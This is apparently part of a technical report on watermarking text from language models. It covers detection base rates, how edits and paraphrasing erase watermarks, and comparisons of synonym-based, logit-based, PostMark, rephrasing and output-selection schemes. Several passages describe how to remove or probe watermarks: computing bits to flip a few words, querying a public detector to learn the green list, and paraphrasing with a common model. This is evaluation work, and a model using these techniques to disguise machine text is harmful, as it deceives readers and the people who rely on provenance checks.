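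The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the text has no watermark. The probability that a text with this score has a watermark also depends on how common watermarked texts are among those being tested. Suppose the company checks 10,000 forum posts, of which 1% are watermarked, with a detector that flags 99% of watermarked texts and 5% of others. The detector flags 99 of the 100 watermarked posts and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 99 of the 594 flagged posts, or about 17%, are watermarked.

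The figure drops to about 6% with the error rates Hao and colleagues found for medical answers. If the company raises its threshold until the false positive rate is 1%, and still catches every watermarked post, the figure is about 50%. That may be good enough to decide which posts an employee should read, but not to accuse a customer. In their 2023 paper, Fernandez and colleagues make the same point about students accused of cheating, and criticise earlier work for concentrating on how many watermarked texts a detector catches.

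A flag is much more reliable for a text that the company already has reason to suspect. If half of such texts are watermarked, about 95% of the flags from the detector with a 5% false positive rate are correct. A post might belong in this group because it repeats the assistant's standard disclaimer, but not just because it turned up in a search of the whole forum.

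## What editing and paraphrasing do to the watermark, and how the alternatives compare

People who copy an assistant's answer often edit it before they post it. Changing one word can affect both its own bit and the next word's, because each bit depends on a word and the one before it.

### How quickly edits weaken the watermark

Yang and colleagues give no formula for this, but a rough estimate is easy to derive. Suppose somebody who doesn't know the bits replaces a random share $q$ of the words. A word keeps its bit for certain only if it and the word before it both stay the same, which has a probability of $(1-q)^2$. Otherwise its bit is random again. The excess of bit-1 words shrinks by this factor while the number of words tested stays the same, so

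$$z_{\text{after}} = (1-q)^2\, z_{\text{before}}$$

Deleting words does less harm. The excess again shrinks by a factor of $(1-q)^2$, but because the text is shorter, the standard deviation of the count also shrinks, by a factor of $\sqrt{1-q}$. The z-score therefore shrinks by a factor of $(1-q)^{1.5}$.

Yang and colleagues' deletion test provides a small check of the formula. When they deleted 10% of the words, the average z-score was 3.00 for fast detection and 3.63 for precise detection. From these figures, the formula predicts 2.51 and 3.04 with 20% deleted, and they measured 2.50 and 2.96. By the same formula, the unedited texts should have averaged about 3.5 and 4.25.

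Hao and colleagues ran similar tests on their 400 watermarked answers, using precise detection at the nominal 5% level. The table compares the share they detected with the estimate, which assumes that the unedited texts scored 4.25 on average and that scores vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1.

| Words changed | Replaced: estimate | Replaced: caught | Deleted: estimate | Deleted: caught |
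|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| 20% | 86% | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| 30% | 67% | 70% | 80% | 92% |
| 40% | 45% | 42% | 63% | 78% |
| 50% | 28% | 24% | 44% | 65% |

The estimate is close for replacement but too pessimistic for heavy deletion. If Hao and colleagues' texts started with watermarks stronger than 4.25, the formula would fit deletion better but be too optimistic about replacement. Either way, the watermark survives light editing and mostly disappears once somebody has replaced half the words. With half the words replaced, the detector caught 18% to 29% of the watermarked texts, depending on the dataset.

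The deletion test also supports the argument for a watermark that is only present or absent. Yang and colleagues adapted their 2022 scheme to the same statistical test by giving it a message made entirely of 1s. When they raised the share of deleted words from 10% to 20%, the 2022 scheme's z-score fell by 35%, while the 2023 method's fell by 17% under fast detection. The z-score for Abdelnabi and Fritz's neural network fell by only 10%, but the network had produced phrases such as "the second Buddhist change of the evening".

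An attacker who can compute the bits needs far fewer edits to defeat detection than someone editing at random. In the invented example from the section on detection, precise detection tested 60 words in a 200-word answer and found 50 bit-1 words, for a z-score of 5.2. A random editor would need to replace about 44% of all the words, or 88 of them, to bring the average score down to the 5% threshold. An attacker who can compute the bits needs to turn only 14 of the bit-1 words into bit-0 words. Because the published method has no secret key, anybody can do this if suitable synonyms exist.

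Pasting the answer into a longer document also lowers the score, even if every word stays the same. If the watermarked passage makes up a share $f$ of the document, z is multiplied by $\sqrt{f}$, so the same answer inside a 2,000-word article would score about 1.6. Testing smaller stretches of text separately can remedy this, with a higher threshold to allow for the extra tests. *TextSeal* describes a detector that does this for a generation-time watermark. It found 400 watermarked tokens in a document of 12,000, whereas tests on the whole document stopped giving significant results once the document reached about 4,000 tokens.

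### Marking only words in stable positions

Hao and colleagues tried to make the 2023 method more robust by watermarking fewer words. Their program never replaces names or keywords. A parser labels the grammatical role of each remaining word, and the program watermarks only the words whose roles tend to survive small edits. Each replacement keeps the original word's role, so the detector should be able to find the same positions again.

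This helps against moderate word replacement. With 30% of the words replaced, their detector caught 314 of the 400 watermarked texts, compared with 278 for the 2023 method. With 50% replaced, the advantage nearly disappeared, at 99 texts to 95. On medical answers, their method did worse than the 2023 method with either 40% or 50% of the words replaced. It also did no better against deletion overall, and with half the words deleted it caught 225 texts, compared with 261 for the 2023 method.

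This is probably because the detector has to parse the edited text. Heavy editing changes the sentence structure, so the parser selects different words, whose bits are random. Yang and colleagues' fast detection avoids this problem because it tests every word that passes the part-of-speech filter.

Hao and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to polish some of the sentences in each text. Their watermark was stronger than the 2023 method's on three of the four datasets, but it almost vanished when 90% of the sentences were polished. It is also slow to add, taking 40 to 76 seconds for answers that averaged 115 to 208 tokens.

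### Does removing the watermark damage the meaning?

Yang and colleagues accept that enough editing will erase their watermark. Their claim is that an attacker can't erase it without damaging the text. They tested four kinds of attack on varying shares of each text:

- **Re-translation:** they used Baidu and DeepL to translate English sentences into Chinese and back.
- **Polishing:** they asked GPT-3.5 to polish sentences without changing the meaning, which weakened the watermark more than re-translation did.
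- **Deletion:** the watermark remained easy to detect with up to 30% of the words deleted, but almost disappeared at 50%.
- **Synonym replacement:** they used their own synonym generator, and the watermark almost disappeared at 50%.

With half the text re-translated, the F1 score stayed above 0.75. F1 combines the share of watermarked texts that the detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. If half the texts are watermarked, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67, so 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds. At a 5% false positive rate, an F1 of 0.75 means the detector catches about 63% of the watermarked texts.

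The claim about damage clearly holds for deletion, since nobody can use a text with half its words missing. For re-translation and polishing, Yang and colleagues rely largely on METEOR, which fell to about 0.5 when GPT-3.5 polished 60% of the text. But METEOR compares wording, so it also penalises harmless rephrasing. When their own watermark lowered the METEOR score, Yang and colleagues used embedding similarity to argue that the meaning survived, so a similar fall after an attack isn't good evidence that the meaning was destroyed.

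The synonym attack raises the same difficulty. The attacker's replacements pass the same similarity checks as the company's, so if those checks preserve meaning when the company adds the watermark, they should also preserve it reasonably well when the attacker removes the watermark. But the attacker has to change more words, so more small errors can accumulate.

Chang and colleagues ran a much harder test in the PostMark study. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts in each setting one sentence at a time, with the preceding text as context, because paraphrasing a whole text at once often loses important content. They measured the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

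In eight settings covering four language models and two kinds of writing task, the detector caught 81% to 99% of texts with the 2023 watermark before paraphrasing and 0.4% to 3% afterwards. Flagging texts at random would catch 1%, so paraphrasing removed practically all of the evidence of the watermark.

Chang and colleagues used the default similarity settings and fast detection. Precise detection would have done little better against paraphrasing. On 200 texts from GPT-4, it caught 100% before paraphrasing and 3.5% afterwards, compared with 99% and 0.5% for fast detection.

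The ninth setting used news articles written by OPT-1.3B, a small older model. The detector caught only 1.2% of these before paraphrasing and none afterwards. Chang and colleagues don't explain the low initial rate. Yang and colleagues' watermark had worked about as well on news written by people as on ChatGPT's answers, so a fault in this run seems more likely than a problem with watermarking news. The result is poor evidence about paraphrasing, because there was hardly any detectable watermark to remove.

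These figures show that an attacker needs only a language model that was already ordinary in 2023, with no special skill or knowledge of the watermark. Yang and colleagues' claim of robustness therefore depends on their assumption that attackers won't completely rewrite a text. The figures don't measure how well each paraphrase preserved the original's meaning.

### Comparison with logit-based watermarks

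Yang and colleagues did not test their method against Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark. They called the two approaches "more complementary than competitive", since only the model's owner can use Kirchenbauer's. Chang and colleagues tested both, along with their own method, PostMark, and Unigram, a variant of Kirchenbauer's watermark that uses the same green list at every position. The table leaves out the OPT-1.3B setting.

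| Method | Works on finished text | Caught before paraphrase | Caught after paraphrase | Judge preferred it or called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | 81–99% | 0.4–3% | 45–55% |
| PostMark | Yes | 96–99.7% | 46–73% | 64–74% |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | No | 86–100% | 16–75% | 37–57% |
| Unigram | No | 97–99.8% | 32–93% | 17–54% |

Chang and colleagues set δ to 4, instead of the more usual 2, for both logit-based watermarks to help them survive paraphrasing. They could not test these watermarks on GPT-4 because they had no access to its logits.

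Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark also depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, but it starts with a higher z-score, averaging about 8.4 in their 200-token texts with δ at 2. If a paraphrase cuts that score to 30% of its original value, it is still 2.5, just above the threshold for 1% false positives. A synonym watermark that starts at 4.0 would fall to 1.2. The synonym program has fewer chances to raise its score because it can change only words that have an acceptable substitute.

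Unigram survives better because a token's colour doesn't depend on its neighbours. Under random replacement, its z-score is multiplied by $1-q$ instead of $(1-q)^2$. But the fixed list is easier to discover. An attacker can submit "apple" repeated many times to a public detector and learn from the result whether "apple" is green.

Both logit-based watermarks did worse on models with low entropy, which are usually confident about the next token. On continuations of Wikipedia passages, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark survived paraphrasing in 75% of texts from the base version of Llama-3-8B. It survived in only 22% of texts from the version trained to follow instructions, which had less than half the entropy and is the kind of model companies mostly use.

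For the quality ratings, GPT-4-Turbo compared 100 watermarked texts from each model with unwatermarked ones for relevance, coherence and interest. The 2023 method's ratings of 45% to 55% suggest that its substitutions rarely spoil a text as a whole. With only 100 pairs, differences of a few points mean little. GPT-4-Turbo also wasn't asked whether the watermarked version kept the same meaning, so a fluent answer with one wrong medical term could still be rated highly.

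A company could still add its own watermark to the model owner's, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but each substitution would damage the first watermark. Replacing 10% of the words at random would reduce the z-score of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark by about 19%. The loss would be greater for a watermark that hashes more preceding tokens.

### Inserting words with PostMark

PostMark is more robust because it ties the watermark to the subject of the text. It has a secret table that assigns each of 3,266 common words an embedding taken from a random document. The program then works as follows:

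1. It computes an embedding of the finished text and finds the words whose secret embeddings are closest to it.
2. From these, it keeps the words whose real meanings best suit the text. The number of words is 12% of the text's length by default.
3. It asks GPT-4o to rewrite the text so that it includes them, ten words at a time.

The detector computes a new word list from the text it is checking and counts how many of the listed words, or close synonyms, it contains. Paraphrasing changes the wording but not the subject, so the detector produces mostly the same list. Many of the inserted words also survive because they are now part of what the text is about.

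The drawback is the added content, which made the watermarked texts 59% to 75% longer than the originals. Some additions were harmless, such as "of imprisonment" after a list of prison sentences. Others were invented details or metaphors, including a remark that a mountain sustains life "almost as if it wears an armor of resilience". In a test on biographies, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 40.2% to 37.3%, about the same drop as with the two logit-based watermarks. A health company would have good reason to worry if a program added claims to its answers after the original model had finished.

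The added length also makes PostMark's high quality ratings harder to interpret, because language models used as judges tend to favour longer texts. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that human readers rated the watermarked text much less favourably than GPT-4-Turbo did. Their two annotators still judged it at least as good as the original in most of the 20 pairs they read.

Inserting fewer words improves quality but weakens the watermark. Cutting the insertions to 6% of the text's length raised the judge's rating from 64% to 84% but lowered the share of texts caught after paraphrasing from 59% to 21%. With insertions at 30%, the detector caught 98%, but the rating was only 55%.

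Watermarking 500 texts of about 300 tokens cost $18.50 in API fees, or 3.7 cents each. (Chang and colleagues also report $1.20 per 100 tokens, but their total works out to 1.2 cents per 100 tokens.) Generating and watermarking a text took 36.6 seconds on average, compared with 21.6 for the 2023 method and 17.5 for the method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

### Rephrasing with a second model

A company that can't see the logits of its supplier's model can use a smaller model of its own to rephrase the finished text and add a logit-based watermark as it writes. Fernandez and colleagues studied this approach in 2025. The company pays to generate every answer twice, but it can watermark nearly all of the text instead of only the words with good synonyms.

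The best of the watermarks they tried, when the model sampled its words in the ordinary way, was Gumbel-max. For each possible next token $v$, the program computes a pseudorandom number $r_v$ between 0 and 1 from a secret key and the preceding tokens. If the model gives that token a probability $p_v$, the program picks the token with the largest value of

$$r_v^{1/p_v}$$

Averaged over random keys, this chooses each token exactly as often as the model would. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of $r$, which the detector can recognise with the key.

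On Wikipedia passages of 400 to 600 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced a median p-value of about 0.00015 at a standard sampling temperature, with an average embedding similarity of 0.954 to the original. A higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more varied, gave a much stronger watermark and a slightly lower similarity. Larger models preserved meaning better but left weaker watermarks, because their phrasing varied less.

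Rephrasing can lose content that a synonym program would have left alone. Fernandez and colleagues rephrased the scene in *A Christmas Carol* where Scrooge blames the ghost on something he ate. They say the new version keeps the factual content, but it omits "a crumb of cheese" from the list of foods and replaces the pun on "gravy" and "grave" with "gristle" and "flesh". Rephrasing 4,000-token documents all at once shortened them by 30%, so they recommend working in sections.

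Code is much harder to rephrase because most changes break it. When the 8-billion-parameter model rewrote short Python programs at a high temperature, 71% still passed their tests. The detector caught 29% of those at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With a 70-billion-parameter model, 90% passed and the detector caught none. The synonym method has no obvious solution to this problem, since replacing a programming keyword with a synonym would also break the program.

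The main experiments used unedited rephrasings, so they don't show whether this approach resists paraphrasing better than the 2023 method. The watermarks hashed two preceding tokens, so by the same reasoning as before, random replacement should multiply the excess by $(1-q)^3$. The excess should therefore decline faster than the synonym watermark's, although strong settings start from a much higher score.

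*TextSeal* improves on Gumbel-max by switching between two secret keys, so that the same prompt can produce different answers. It adds the watermark during generation and needs the logits, but a company could use it in its own rephrasing model. In 6,000 comparisons, human readers showed no overall preference between watermarked and ordinary answers. Average scores on coding tests fell by about two points, mostly because some programs lacked a required import line. These results come from a model answering questions directly, so they don't measure any quality lost in rephrasing.

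### Choosing among several outputs

*A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) describes a way to watermark text without rewriting it. The company asks the model for several possible continuations, scores each with a secret key, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It then continues from that text in the same way until the answer is complete. Under certain independence assumptions, the method doesn't change the probability of any answer, so the watermark shouldn't make the writing worse.

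Bahri and Wieting's method needs only black-box access, but the company must apply it while requesting the answer and pay for all the rejected continuations. Bahri and Wieting criticise the 2023 method for the amount of computation BERT requires, yet one of their own settings generates 16 continuations for every 50 tokens of text. They suggest that a company with less money could request one answer and have a cheaper model paraphrase it to produce the alternatives.

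With 16 continuations of up to 50 tokens, the area under the ROC curve was 0.927 on unedited text. Replacing 10% of the tokens at random lowered it to 0.831, and paraphrasing with Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered it to 0.505, which is almost the same as guessing. Paraphrasing also lowered the area for Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark, with δ at 4, from 0.998 to 0.664, even though the paraphrased texts were measured only at lengths of 150 tokens or more. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a stronger paraphraser than GPT-3.5, and this version of the watermark hashed more tokens together, so each edit did more damage.
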